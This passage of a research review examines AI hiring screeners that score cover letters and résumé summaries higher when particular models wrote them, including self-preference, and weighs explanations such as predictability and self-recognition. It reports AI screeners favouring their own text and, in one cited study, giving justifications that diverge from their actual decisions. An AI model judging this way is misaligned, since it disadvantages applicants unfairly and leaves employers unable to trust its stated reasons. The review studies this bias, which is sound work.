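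The nine commercial models also served as the screeners, under three conditions. The CV alone gives a baseline score for the candidate before any model has written on their behalf. The letter alone shows how the screener responds to the prose, and both together come closest to a real application. The screeners scored everything four times, producing 18,000 scores for the CVs and 198,000 for each of the two conditions with letters, or 414,000 in total.

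The screeners agreed closely about the candidates. The rank correlation between two screeners, which is 1 when they put the candidates in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated, averaged 0.92 for the CV alone, 0.88 for the letter alone and 0.91 for both. The letters were also tailored to the job, since two letters by the same model for the same job resembled each other far more than two letters for different jobs. Random scoring or interchangeable letters would therefore not explain any disagreement between the screeners about writers.

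### How the preference gap works

The central measure is the preference gap, which is how many points a screener adds or subtracts, on average, when a letter comes from a particular writer model. For screener $e$ and writer $w$, it is

$$\Delta(e,w)=\frac{1}{500}\sum_{j,c}\left(s_{e,j,c,w}-\bar{s}_{e,j,c}\right).$$

The score $s_{e,j,c,w}$ is what the screener gives candidate $c$ for job $j$ with a letter by writer $w$, averaged over the four readings, and $\bar{s}_{e,j,c}$ is the screener's average score for that candidate and job across all eleven letters. Subtracting this average removes everything that stays the same from letter to letter, including the candidate's ability and the screener's general strictness. The sum runs over the 500 combinations of candidate and job.

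Suppose Joan is one of the fifty candidates for the accountant's job, and DeepSeek V4 Flash reads her CV with each of her eleven letters in turn. It gives nine of the letters 5.00 and another 4.75. It reads the letter it wrote four times and scores it 5, 5, 5 and 6, an average of 5.25. Joan's average over all eleven letters is then 5.00, and the letter by DeepSeek V4 Flash is 0.25 above that. For another candidate the difference might be zero or negative. The actual average difference over all 500 combinations was +0.22, which is the entry for DeepSeek V4 Flash as both screener and writer when it can see the CV.

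Since the scores are whole numbers, a gap of +0.22 is equivalent to one extra point in about 22 of every 100 readings. That would matter to few applicants except those on the borderline.

For each screener, the eleven gaps must add up to zero. If a couple of writers do very badly, the others will have positive gaps even if the screener has no preference among them. A small positive gap may therefore reflect the weak writers in the comparison more than the writer that has it.

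### What screeners prefer when they see only the letter

When the nine screeners saw only the letter, they most preferred those written by Gemini 3.5 Flash, with an average preference gap of +0.45 points. GPT-4o-mini was close behind at +0.44, followed by Gemini 3 Flash at +0.36. GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 were slightly below average, at −0.12 and −0.19. The two laptop models did worst, with DeepSeek-R1-8B at −0.26 and Llama-3.1-8B at −0.53, and every screener marked them down.

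The gap between the highest-rated and lowest-rated writing models is just under one point on a ten-point scale. The better-matched candidates averaged 6.05 in this condition and the worse-matched ones 4.16, a difference of 1.89. Replacing a letter by Llama-3.1-8B with one by Gemini 3.5 Flash therefore raised the score about half as much as being in the better-matched half of the candidates, which is a large effect for a change that adds nothing to anyone's qualifications.

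A newer model did not necessarily write a more successful letter. GPT-4o-mini beat GPT-5-mini by more than half a point.

The screeners largely agreed on these preferences, and a letter that one company's model scored highly usually scored highly with another's. For each candidate, Pagan and colleagues ranked the eleven letters by each screener's scores and compared the rankings. The average correlation was 0.63, and the lowest between any two screeners was 0.52. The screeners agreed less about letters than about candidates.

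Agreement between screeners also complicates claims of favouritism. Gemini 3.5 Flash ranked its own letters about two places above the middle of the eleven, and those by Gemini 3 Flash nearly as high. Pagan and colleagues call this a combination of self-preference and favouritism within the model family. But the other screeners also ranked both Gemini models' letters highly, and the two models came first and third overall, so some of the apparent favouritism towards Google's models is a preference that other screeners share.

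### What changes when the screener also sees the CV

Adding the CV shrank the largest average gap from +0.45 to +0.12 and changed the models' ranking. GPT-5-mini rose from below average to joint first with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and DeepSeek V4 Flash came next at +0.10. GPT-4o-mini, which had been within a hundredth of a point of the lead, fell to −0.05. The laptop models stayed at the bottom.

The most likely reason for the smaller gaps is that the screener no longer has to infer the candidate's qualifications from the letter. A letter that makes a candidate sound like an accountant can substitute for evidence that they are one only when the screener has no CV. The average scores fit this explanation. Better-matched candidates averaged 4.20 with the CV alone, 6.05 with the letter alone and 4.83 with both, which is much closer to the CV-only score. Worse-matched candidates averaged 1.95, 4.16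 and 2.71 respectively.

GPT-4o-mini's fall fits the same explanation, because its letters follow the wording of the job advertisement more closely than any other writer's. When a screener is given only the letter, it may treat this similarity as evidence that the candidate suits the job.

The audit's largest gaps between models shrank when the screeners also saw the CV. The résumé-summary experiment's gaps of 80 or 90 points might well shrink too if its screeners could see the rest of the résumé.

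When screeners saw both the CV and the letter, better-matched candidates scored 2.12 points above worse-matched ones, about 18 times as much as a 0.12-point advantage over the average letter. The average gap varied somewhat among screeners, however. Which model wrote a letter affected DeepSeek V3.2's ranking of the letters more when it could see the CV than when it couldn't.

Including the CV also reduced the screeners' agreement about writers, from 0.63 to 0.27. Pagan and colleagues attribute this to noise rather than to different tastes among the screeners, and they are probably right. The CV determines most of the score, and the writer's effect on the rest is small and noisy. When the same screener read the same CV and letter several times, its scores had an average spread of 0.29 points. Averaging four readings cuts the noise roughly in half, to about 0.15, but that is still more than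 the advantage of the most popular writer. The order of the eleven letters for a single candidate is therefore partly luck. Over 500 candidates the luck mostly cancels out, so the average gaps between writers can be real even though two screeners seldom agree on the best letter for a given candidate.

The researchers also compared the writers two at a time, counting how often one writer's letter scored higher than the other's for the same candidate. They counted ties as half a win and left out cases where a screener would have judged its own letter. With the CV present, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini each won 56% of their comparisons and DeepSeek V3.2 won 54%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the weakest of the commercial models at 47%. DeepSeek-R1-8B won 42% and Llama-3.1-8B won 36%. The lowest win rates are further from 50% than the highest, so avoiding a poor writer seems to matter more than finding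 the best one. Small differences in score could still keep some candidates off a shortlist, depending on how many others are close to the cut-off.

### How much of this is self-preference

As the general preferences weakened, the screeners' self-preference became easier to see. With the CV present, DeepSeek V4 Flash gave its own letters the largest bonus (+0.22 points), followed by GPT-5-mini (+0.19) and Gemini 3.5 Flash (+0.14). Claude Haiku 4.5 gave its own letters almost exactly its average score (a difference of −0.001).

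Pagan and colleagues use these figures to measure self-preference, but the figures also include any advantage the letters would have had with other screeners. The published averages allow a rough correction. DeepSeek V4 Flash's letters had an average gap of +0.10 across all nine screeners, or about +0.09 across the eight other than DeepSeek itself. DeepSeek's own gap of +0.22 is therefore about 0.13 points higher than the others' average. The same calculation gives a difference of about 0.08 for GPT-5-mini but only 0.02 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which rated its own letters hardly more favourably than the other screeners did.

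The correction probably goes in the opposite direction for Claude Haiku 4.5. The other screeners preferred a rival's letter to Haiku's slightly more than half the time, so Haiku, which rates its own letters as average, may favour them slightly more than the other screeners do.

All of these amounts are small. If Joan guessed that the employer used DeepSeek V4 Flash and chose it to write her letter, self-preference would gain her about an eighth of a point. That gain would depend on her guess being right, and the estimate comes from results for one version of one model.

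The effect looks far larger in a marketing study. In a press release for its research and résumé-screening tool, the AI company i10X (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended hiring on 84% of the résumés it wrote and 42% of those GPT wrote, while GPT marked down its own résumés. However, the test covered only 100 profiles, and the release gives too little detail to check the results.

### Whom the audit leaves out

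No human wrote any of the letters, so the audit can't show where Joan's own letter would rank. Pagan and colleagues say their estimates of the harm to strong candidates are almost certainly lower bounds, since applicants who use no AI face a larger gap. They may be right, but their evidence for the larger gap comes from earlier work, including the résumé experiment, which hid the rest of the résumé.

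None of the candidates had chosen to apply for the job either. Someone who wants to be a construction planner usually has a reason that a letter can mention, but a model given a stranger's CV has no such reason to include.

Perhaps as a result, the screeners gave most of the candidates low scores. Even with both documents, the better-matched half averaged less than 5, and the instructions defined scores of 4 to 6 as relevant background without enough specific experience. The researchers acknowledge that their results may not apply to candidates a recruiter would call excellent.

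The low scores could also make the preferences look smaller than they are for plausible applicants. If a screener gives a very weak candidate 2 out of 10 whatever the letter says, the preference gap for that candidate is zero, which lowers the average gap. The gaps might be larger among candidates near the cut-off, who have the most to gain or lose from a letter. Measuring the gaps separately for strong and weak candidates would show whether they are.

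Pagan and colleagues present the poor results of the laptop models as a disadvantage for applicants who can't pay for a better model. But both laptop models have about 8 billion parameters, and the audit included no hosted model known to be the same size, so letters from small models may do worse with screeners wherever the models run. The researchers acknowledge this, and note that separating the effects of size and hosting would take models of the same size hosted in different ways. The licence is not the cause, because DeepSeek's commercial models, which anyone may also download but which are far too large for a laptop, did much better.

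Also, few poorer applicants are likely to write their letters this way. Installing a model on a laptop takes some technical confidence and a reasonably good machine, whereas anyone with a phone can use the free version of a commercial chatbot. If most people without a subscription do that, the difference that matters is between the free and paid versions of the same service, which the audit was not designed to compare.

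## From a preference to a place on the shortlist

A screener can prefer the model-written version of Joan's summary every time without affecting whether she gets an interview. If she is clearly the best or worst bookkeeper in the pile, the wording won't change the result. It matters only when she is near the cut-off. The preference's effect on shortlists depends on how strong it is compared with the differences between candidates, which an experiment can't measure if it only compares versions of the same candidate's summary.

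Two studies simulated the shortlisting itself. Xu and colleagues had model-written summaries compete with human-written ones for interview places. Pagan and colleagues counted how often a weaker candidate with a letter written by one model overtook a stronger candidate with a letter written by another.

### Ten summaries, four places

Xu and colleagues ran their simulation 30 times for each of the 24 occupations in their collection. In each run, they drew five candidates from one occupation and entered each twice, once with the candidate's own summary and once with a summary the screener had written. They shuffled the ten summaries and told the screener to name four finalists in order of preference. The screeners were GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B.

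If the screeners had no preference, an average of two places would go to the model-written summaries and two to the human-written ones. The researchers report that, averaged over the three screeners, candidates who used the screener's own model were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in business occupations such as sales and accounting and smallest in agriculture and the car trade, but the 95% interval excluded zero in every occupation. The paper doesn't test why the occupations differ. As a bookkeeper, Joan would face one of the larger disadvantages.

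### What "60% more likely" could mean

In ordinary English, "60% more likely" describes a ratio. If the model-written summaries take 1.6 places for every one that goes to a human-written summary, the four places divide into

$$\frac{1.6}{2.6}\times 4\approx 2.5 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{2.6}\times 4\approx 1.5.$$

But the figure could also be a difference between shares of the shortlist. The model-written summaries would then take 80% of the four places and the human-written ones 20%, or 3.2 places against 0.8. Or it could be a difference between chances of selection. There are five summaries of each kind, so a 60-point difference would mean that a model-written summary has a 70% chance of selection and a human-written one 10%.

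| Meaning of the percentage | Places at 23% (model, human) | Places at 60% (model, human) |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of chances | 2.2, 1.8 | 2.5, 1.5 |
| Difference in shares of the shortlist | 2.5, 1.5 | 3.2, 0.8 |
| Difference in chances of selection | 2.6, 1.4 | 3.5, 0.5 |

The result depends heavily on whether the percentages are differences in shares or ratios. The least affected occupation under the first reading is affected about as badly as the most affected occupation under the second.

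The paper doesn't specify whether "23% to 60% more likely" is a difference in percentage points or a ratio, though some details suggest a difference. The chart of results labels its bars "self-preference bias", which Xu and colleagues define elsewhere as one rate minus another. They also use "more likely" for gaps in percentage points when they describe the pairwise choices. The short version in the conference proceedings doesn't include the simulation. TRAILS's *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, UMD Study Finds*, a summary from an AI institute at the University of Maryland, repeats the figure without explaining it. A difference seems the best guess, but readers can't rule out a ratio, which would mean a much smaller effect.

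### Competing with a double

The pool is unusual because each candidate appears in it twice, once with a human-written summary and once with a model-written one. Suppose that GPT-4o always prefers its own summary when two summaries describe the same person, but gives far more weight to the person's career than to the wording. It will rank the best candidate's two summaries first and second, and the runner-up's third and fourth. A shortlist of four will then contain two model-written and two human-written summaries, the same as an unbiased screener would choose on average.

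If the wording instead outweighs every difference between the five careers, all four places go to model-written summaries. A screener that picks its own version in 100% of pairs can therefore produce anything from an even split to a shortlist of only model-written summaries. The reported results lie between these extremes, so the preference outweighed some of the differences between candidates.

The doubles could make the effect look smaller or larger than it is. They can hide a weak preference, as in the even split, although the same preference might move a few borderline people on or off the shortlist in a pool of ten different candidates. They can also exaggerate a weak preference, because a screener might recognise that two summaries describe the same career and avoid choosing both. Even a slight preference would then give all four places to the model-written versions.

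The screener was prompted to pick the four candidates who were the best fit for "the role", but the prompt didn't describe the role. The screener could probably infer the occupation, since all the candidates shared it, but it couldn't assess their fit for a particular vacancy. As in the pairwise test, it also received only the summaries, so the advantage may well be smaller when an employer supplies the full résumé and a job description.

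### When a weaker candidate has the better letter

Pagan and colleagues gave their screeners the CV, the letter and the job advertisement, and each candidate in the pool was a different person. For each job, a screener first ranked the fifty candidates by CV alone, and the researchers called that screener's top 25 strong and its bottom 25 weaker. They then gave every strong candidate a letter by one writer model and every weaker candidate a letter by another, and ranked all fifty again by the screener's scores for CV and letter together.

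A displacement occurs when a weaker candidate takes a stronger one's place in the top 25. Suppose Joan ranks 25th on her CV and Peter ranks 26th. If Joan scores 4 with the letters added and Peter scores 5, Peter takes her place. If both score 4, Joan keeps it, because the researchers broke ties in favour of the candidate with the stronger CV. This rule probably makes their estimates conservative, since whole-number scores for fifty people produce many ties and an employer might break them differently.

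Some candidates change places even when everybody uses the same writer. To isolate the effect of the mismatch, the researchers subtracted that baseline:

$$\Delta R(w_2,w_1)=R(w_2,w_1)-R(w_1,w_1).$$

Here $R(w_2,w_1)$ is the share of strong candidates who lose their places when the strong group uses writer $w_1$ and the weaker group uses writer $w_2$. The second term is the same share when both groups use $w_1$.

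The baseline averaged 8.2%, or about two strong candidates in 25, and ranged from 7.6% to 9.5% depending on the writer. Pagan and colleagues describe it as scoring noise, but it probably also reflects useful information, because the first ranking uses only the CV and the second adds a letter. If Peter's letter draws attention to relevant experience that was easy to miss in his CV, he may deserve to move up.

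There are 110 possible mismatches between the eleven writers. In the worst one, the strong candidates used Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two small laptop models, and the weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. This displaced a further 7.3% of the strong candidates, or about 1.8 in 25, on top of the baseline. In total, roughly four of the 25 lost their places, a little under half of them because of the mismatch.

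That average covers nine screeners, but an employer may use only one. With GPT-4o-mini as the screener, the extra displacement reached 12.8%, or 3.2 candidates in 25, for three different writers paired against Llama-3.1-8B. DeepSeek V3.2 produced the most total displacement across all pairings.

These examples were constructed to show the worst case. In a real pool, strong and weak candidates would use a mixture of tools, and some of the mismatches would help the strong ones. The people who change places are also likely to be close together in the ranking. If Peter replaces Joan, she loses her interview, but the employer loses very little because it has swapped its 25th choice for its 26th.

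The cut-off is generous too, since half the candidates pass. An employer that interviews five people out of fifty sets a much higher one. When the screeners scored the CV alone, their scores varied more among the strong candidates than among the weaker ones, so a small bonus for the letter might move fewer people past a cut-off near the top than past one in the middle. The test used a single cut-off, so it doesn't show whether this happens.

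### How the odds change as more applicants use AI

Both simulations fix how each candidate's application is written. In the résumé simulation, exactly half the résumés are model-written. Xu and colleagues describe the result as a candidate's advantage over submitting a human-written résumé, but how much Joan would gain by switching to a model-written one also depends on what the other candidates submit.

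An invented example shows how. Ten equally qualified people apply for four places, and anyone who uses AI is 1.6 times as likely to get one as anyone who doesn't. If $k$ of them use AI, the chances must add up to four places, so a non-user's chance is

$$q=\frac{4}{(10-k)+1.6k}=\frac{4}{10+0.6k},$$

and a user's chance is $1.6q$.

| Applicants who use AI | Chance for each user | Chance for each non-user |
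|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 40% |
| 1 | 60% | 38% |
| 5 | 49% | 31% |
| 9 | 42% | 26% |
| 10 | 40% | – |

The first user gains 20 percentage points, and the other nine applicants lose about two points each, which they would hardly notice. As more applicants use AI, the users' gain over their original 40% chance shrinks because they increasingly compete with one another, and non-users do steadily worse. When half the pool uses AI, roughly the share that surveys of applicants suggest, non-users have a 31% chance of being shortlisted.

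The last non-user can raise her chance of being shortlisted from 26% to 40% by switching. All ten applicants then have a 40% chance, as they did before any of them used AI, and any one who stopped using it would fall to 26%. Applicants can therefore feel strong pressure to use AI even though its spread adds no places to the shortlist.

These numbers depend on the ratio, which comes from the milder interpretation of the résumé simulation. If the true split is 3.2 places to 0.8, AI users are four times as likely to succeed, and the last non-user's chance is only 11%. The example also assumes that the ratio stays the same however many people use AI. The simulation always used an even mix, so it doesn't show whether a single plain summary among nine polished ones would do better or worse than the example suggests.

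### Who bears the loss

Good candidates near the cut-off have the most to lose when the screener marks down their text. Some will have written it themselves, perhaps because they have never used a chatbot or because the advertisement asked applicants not to use one. Others will have used a model whose writing the screener ranks low. Pagan and colleagues point out that a displaced candidate has no way to know that the writer model decided the outcome.

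They call this pattern technological stratification, meaning that applicants are sorted by the tools they can use. They worry about people who can afford only a small free model on a laptop. This group would tend to be poorer, but it wouldn't correspond neatly to race, gender or nationality, the categories that discrimination law usually protects. Xu and colleagues also worry about unequal access across income and language groups. They add that over many rounds of hiring, the dominant model's style could become entrenched in the applications employers receive.

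The audit only partly supports the argument about money. The worst case of displacement does depend on a model that runs on a laptop, but spending more on a commercial model brought no clear benefit. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, from their companies' lighter and cheaper ranges, had the highest win rates when the screener could see the CV. They beat GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers class as full flagship models. On this evidence, an applicant has reason to avoid the smallest models but little reason to pay for the largest.

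The disadvantage can also build up over several applications. For most writers, a low score from one screener doesn't necessarily mean a low score from the next, because the screeners agreed only weakly about the best letter once they had the CV. Applicants who use a model that runs on a laptop can't rely on these differences, because letters by such models ranked low across all nine screeners. If the employers in an industry all buy the same screener, no applicant benefits from differences between screeners.

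### Why neither side notices

Joan could lose interviews this way without suspecting anything. Suppose she writes her own applications for twenty jobs, each with ten applicants, four places and five AI users, as in the earlier example. With a 31% chance each time, she can expect about six interviews, compared with eight if nobody used AI. But luck alone typically moves the number by about two in either direction, so six would look ordinary. She also doesn't see the other applications, and she may not know that a model screened hers.

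The employer has more information, but not what it would need to tell whether its screener favours letters written by particular models. It never interviews the people the screener rejected, and it doesn't know which model, if any, wrote each letter. When a candidate with a good letter disappoints at interview, that looks like a normal screening mistake. Employers can often find signs of demographic bias in their records by comparing, for example, how many men and women pass each stage. Pagan and colleagues note that the records show no comparable signs of a bias towards particular writer models, because employers don't record the writer.

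Asking applicants which model they used would not solve the problem. The employer couldn't check the answers, and it still couldn't separate the effect of the model from differences between the people who use different models. It would need to repeat the audit by Pagan and colleagues with its own screener to separate the two.

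## Why screeners prefer this text

A screener may pick the model's version of Joan's summary over her own because that version is better written or contains more information. It may also favour that version because the wording is predictable, because it recognises its own writing, or because of information it was given about the author. Researchers have tested these explanations mostly outside hiring, on news summaries, chatbot answers and computer code, so much of the evidence about job applications is indirect.

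Asking a screener why it prefers a text would not settle the question. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models on 210 résumés and found that their decisions often diverged from the justifications they gave. Researchers therefore have to infer the cause from how a screener's choices change when the text changes.

### Better or fuller text

If screeners prefer the model's version because it is better, other competent readers should prefer it too. If they prefer it because it contains more information, the preference should weaken when both versions contain the same facts. The résumé experiment by Xu and colleagues partly fits the second explanation, since the preference weakened when the models only revised the candidate's text and had little new information to add. GPT-4o's preference for DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own looks more like a judgement of quality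 than favouritism.

In the cover-letter audit, Pagan and colleagues examined in more detail what screeners reward. They measured 20 features of each letter, including its length, readability, emotional tone and similarity to the job advertisement and the CV. For each screener, they then ran a ridge regression, which estimates the weight of each feature while limiting the extreme estimates that overlapping features can produce. They left out similarity to the CV when the screener saw only the letter.

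Each weight is the number of points the predicted score rises when a feature increases by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation among the letters. Similarity to the job advertisement had the largest average weight, about 0.83, followed by readability at about 0.30. All nine screeners gave higher scores to letters that resembled the advertisement and to letters with longer words, and lower scores to letters with more paragraphs.

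On the readability scale that the researchers used, plain English scores 60 to 70, but the average for each writer model fell between 6 and 21, in the range for very difficult text. The screeners therefore favoured letters that were only a little less dense than the rest. They also favoured long words, which tend to make text harder to read, and almost none of the writers produced letters with the ideal combination of the two.

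The weights help to explain why some writers did well. GPT-4o-mini's letters were 0.59 standard deviations closer to the advertisement than average. Multiplying this by the weight on similarity, 0.83, gives an expected advantage of about 0.49 points, close to the 0.44 its letters gained. As a screener, GPT-4o-mini gave similarity to the advertisement the least weight of any model (0.60), so it was not the source of this preference. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave similarity the most weight (1.10).

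GPT-5, by contrast, wrote the letters that least resembled the advertisement, which lowered their scores by 0.45 points under the weights it applied as a screener. Evidently, a model does not always write the kind of letter it prefers when screening.

When the screeners also had the CV, similarity to the CV and similarity to the advertisement each had a weight of 0.60. This may be why GPT-5-mini did so much better in that condition, since its letters are closer to the CV than to the advertisement. GPT-4o-mini's letters are closer to the advertisement.

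### How much the writing features explain

These weights do not measure the effect of wording alone, because the regression, as Pagan and colleagues describe it, does not adjust for the candidate's strength. If Joan has done exactly the work an advertisement describes, her letter will tend to resemble the advertisement whichever model writes it, and she will deserve a higher score. Readability also varies with the candidate's strength. Most of the models wrote more readable letters for better-matched candidates, by as much as 0.8 standard deviations for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

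The regression also predicts some results poorly. With the CV present, it predicts that DeepSeek V4 Flash will have the largest advantage of any writer, a total of 2.44 points across the nine screeners, or about 0.27 each. The actual average was 0.10. For GPT-4o-mini in the letter-only condition, it predicts an average of 0.33, which is closer to the actual 0.44.

A separate analysis does take the candidate into account. Pagan and colleagues measured how much of the variation in scores different kinds of information can explain, on a scale from 0 to 1. They started with the job, the screener's identity and the score the screener gave the CV alone, then added either the writer model's identity or the measured features of the text.

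| Information used to explain the scores | CV and letter | Letter only |
|---|---|---|
| Job, screener and CV-only score | 0.906 | 0.669 |
| The same, plus the writer's identity | 0.911 | 0.695 |
| The same, plus the text features | 0.910 | 0.706 |

Pagan and colleagues write that the features explain almost as much of the remaining variation as the writer's identity does, and give the figures 0.910 and 0.911. Both figures are totals that include the 0.906 explained by the job, the screener and the CV, not shares of the remaining variation. The features and the writer's identity each explain only about a twentieth of what remains.

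The researchers conclude that there is little evidence of an unmeasured "writer fingerprint", something about a writer model that affects the score but isn't captured by the features. They may be right, but two similar totals from separate regressions don't prove it. Letters by the same writer differ in their features, so the features can predict differences in score that have nothing to do with the writer. For example, the features might explain why Joan's letter beats Peter's when DeepSeek wrote both, while the writer's identity explains why DeepSeek's letters beat Llama's. Adding either one to a regression could then explain about 0.005 more of the variation, even with no overlap between them.

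Pagan and colleagues do not report a regression that includes both the features and the writer's identity, which would show how much the two overlap. If the total stayed at about 0.911, the features would already capture what matters about the writer. If it rose towards 0.915, the features would be explaining something else.

### Why an explained preference can still be unfair

Even if the measured features fully explained the preference, it could still be harmful. A screener that took off a point for every extra paragraph would be entirely predictable, but it would still reject people for a reason unrelated to the job. Pagan and colleagues make the more limited point that a preference with known causes is easier to deal with, because an employer can monitor a few features of the text without understanding how the model works internally.

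Similarity to the advertisement is the hardest feature to judge. Joan's letter may resemble the advertisement because she has the right experience, or because a model borrowed the advertisement's phrases. In the audit, letters for the better-matched candidates were on average slightly more similar to the CV than to the advertisement. Letters for the worse-matched candidates were on average closer to the advertisement, and all eleven writers showed this shift. Pagan and colleagues suggest that the writers make up for a weak CV by echoing the advertisement. To the extent that this works, the screener credits candidates with experience they may not have.

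The small amounts of variation in the table don't show that the effect on applicants is small, since a small difference can still move someone near the cut-off above or below it. The researchers warn against using the analysis of variation to judge the harm to candidates' rankings.

The regression also shows what the screeners prefer but not why. A screener might favour long words because they make a letter more precise, or because its training made long words familiar, and the regression would give word length the same weight in either case.

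### Text that the screener finds predictable

A language model writes by repeatedly estimating which word, or part of a word, is likely to come next. It can make the same estimates for a text that someone else has written. Perplexity measures how surprising the text is to the model, based on the probability the model gave to each word before reaching it. If those probabilities are $p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_N$, then

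$$\text{perplexity} = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_N)^{-1/N}.$$

Suppose Joan writes that she has "a knack for sums", and a model changes this to "a proven track record". After "a", the screener might give "proven" a probability of 0.2, then "track" 0.8 and "record" 0.8. For Joan's phrase, it might give "knack" 0.02, "for" 0.8 and "sums" 0.008. These invented numbers give

$$(0.2\times0.8\times0.8)^{-1/3}\approx 2 \quad\text{and}\quad (0.02\times0.8\times0.008)^{-1/3}\approx 20.$$

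A perplexity of 2 means the model was about as uncertain at each step as if it had been choosing between two equally likely words. For Joan's phrase, the equivalent was twenty words. Models usually give their own text low perplexity because they generated it by choosing words they rated as likely.

This suggests that a model could favour its own writing without recognising it. If screeners prefer predictable text, they will tend to prefer their own, but they should rate another writer's text just as highly when it is equally predictable.

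Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this with 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots and vote for the better one. They first measured self-preference by comparing the models' choices with the votes, much as Xu and colleagues later did with their human readers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred another model's. This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight models tested.

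One of their examples shows how small the difference between two answers can be. A user asks for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 lists some, while GPT-4 first explains that it can't see the objects around the user. The human voter preferred the direct answer, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer with the disclaimer.

The researchers then grouped pairs of answers by how much their perplexity differed and checked how often each model chose the more predictable one. Four of the six models in this test favoured predictable answers more strongly than people did. When the difference in perplexity was similar, the same four treated their own answers much like those of other models. Wataoka and colleagues conclude that models prefer their own answers because the text is familiar to them, rather than because they wrote it.

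This part of the study leaves out GPT-4, the model with the strongest self-preference, because the researchers couldn't obtain its perplexity scores. Of the four models that fit the explanation, two had shown almost no self-preference. The researchers also tested newer Llama models, which again favoured predictable text more than people did. But the conversations contained no answers by those models, so the researchers couldn't test how the models judge their own writing.

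Predictable text may also be better in ways that a model detects and voters overlook. To rule this out, researchers would have to change a text's predictability without changing its quality, but Wataoka and colleagues only compared existing answers.

A later test gives mixed support to the idea that familiarity explains self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) had models judge answers against a list of criteria and measured whether they rated their own more favourably, using a ratio where values above 1 indicate self-preference. Among the quarter of answers most predictable to each judge, the ratio was 1.48 for programming problems but only 1.03 for health questions. Familiarity could therefore account for most of the self-preference on the health questions, but apparently not on the programming problems. Even there the comparison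 is rough, since a judge's own answers may be more predictable than the others within the same quarter.

Neither hiring experiment measured perplexity, but familiarity could explain why screeners from different companies all favour model-written summaries over human-written ones. Models trained on similar text may predict one another's prose well. A preference for familiar text could also put Joan at a disadvantage for using an unusual phrase that a human reader might enjoy.

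### Whether a model recognises its own writing

Xu and colleagues suggest instead that screeners prefer their own text because they implicitly recognise it. They base this on earlier research and did not test whether the screeners in their study could do this. If recognition is the cause, a screener should favour its own text over equally good and equally predictable text by another model, and the preference should disappear when the screener can't tell the two apart.

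The main evidence comes from Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two collections. They showed each model its own summary beside one written by another model or a person. They asked the model which summary was better and, in a separate prompt, which one it had written.

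When shown two summaries, GPT-4 identified its own 73.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. All three models found their own summaries easiest to tell apart from human-written ones, and they also preferred their own most strongly in those comparisons. Recognition was much harder when a model saw only one summary at a time. Only GPT-4 then had any real ability to identify the author, and it usually answered that it had not written the summary even when it had. This matters for hiring because screening software often scores applications one at a time.

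Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, using examples from 500 articles. Both reached more than 90% accuracy. The better the models became at recognising their own summaries, the more they preferred them, and the relationship was roughly a straight line. The researchers also trained versions of the models on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels or comparing the lengths of summaries, and these fell along the same line.

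The researchers caution that this correlation does not prove that recognition causes the preference. They tested one alternative explanation, that the training had improved the models' writing and so made their summaries both easier to recognise and better. The models did not generally prefer the summaries written after the training.

There are two other possible explanations. The training rewarded a model for choosing its own summary from a pair, and the model may have kept choosing it when the question changed from "which did you write?" to "which is better?". The unrelated tasks can't rule this out, because none of them rewarded the model for choosing its own text. A model might also answer both questions by picking the summary it finds more predictable, which would make recognition and preference rise together.

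The 2026 study of judging by criteria found a similar link in judges that had no extra training. Its researchers asked each judge whether it had written each answer, then compared the judge's own answers that it claimed with those it did not. On the programming problems, the self-preference ratio for claimed answers was 1.88, and the study reports a clear separation between the two groups. This supports the recognition explanation, although a judge may also be more likely to claim an answer because it rated it highly.

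### Favouritism or poor judgement

Some apparent self-preference may be poor judgement rather than favouritism. A model that gets a maths problem wrong may then choose its own answer over a correct one because it cannot tell which is right. It might have chosen the same wrong answer if another model had written it.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares a judge's treatment of its own answers with a baseline that uses other models of similar ability. On MATH500, a set of maths problems, this correction removed almost 99% of the measured self-preference on average. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the preference remained statistically significant for seven of the eleven models. The correction also changed which models looked most biased, moving Qwen2.5-72B from third least biased to most biased on programming tasks.

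These results make it hard to attribute the preference entirely to quality or entirely to bias. Much of what earlier tests counted as favouritism may have been poor judgement, but some models still favour their own text after the correction.

The two are harder to separate in hiring, because a résumé summary has no correct answer. One substitute is the judgement of models that wrote neither text, which *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) uses as its standard, following earlier work. Like the comparison between screeners in the cover-letter audit, this can reveal self-preference but not a taste that all the models share. If all nine screeners overrate polished phrases, a panel of them would count those phrases as quality. Testing for a general preference for AI-written text therefore requires human judgements, even though people have biases too.

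### When someone names the author

An author's name can also affect how models judge a text. For *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write ten blog posts from the same ten titles. The models then judged all 30 posts without authors' names, with the correct names and with the names swapped.

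When the posts had no names, Gemini chose its own as the best of the three 45% of the time. With the correct names, this fell to 11%. When Gemini's posts carried Claude's name, Gemini chose them 51% of the time. The posts were the same throughout, so changing the name alone moved the result by 40 percentage points. When the models rated the posts for qualities such as coherence, changing the names moved the ratings by no more than 12 points.

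The model names in this study seem to have worked like brands, with Claude's generally helping a post and Gemini's generally hurting it. Saraf and colleagues write at one point that the models favoured posts they believed to be their own, but Gemini's own name made it less likely to choose a post. With only ten titles, the exact percentages deserve little weight.

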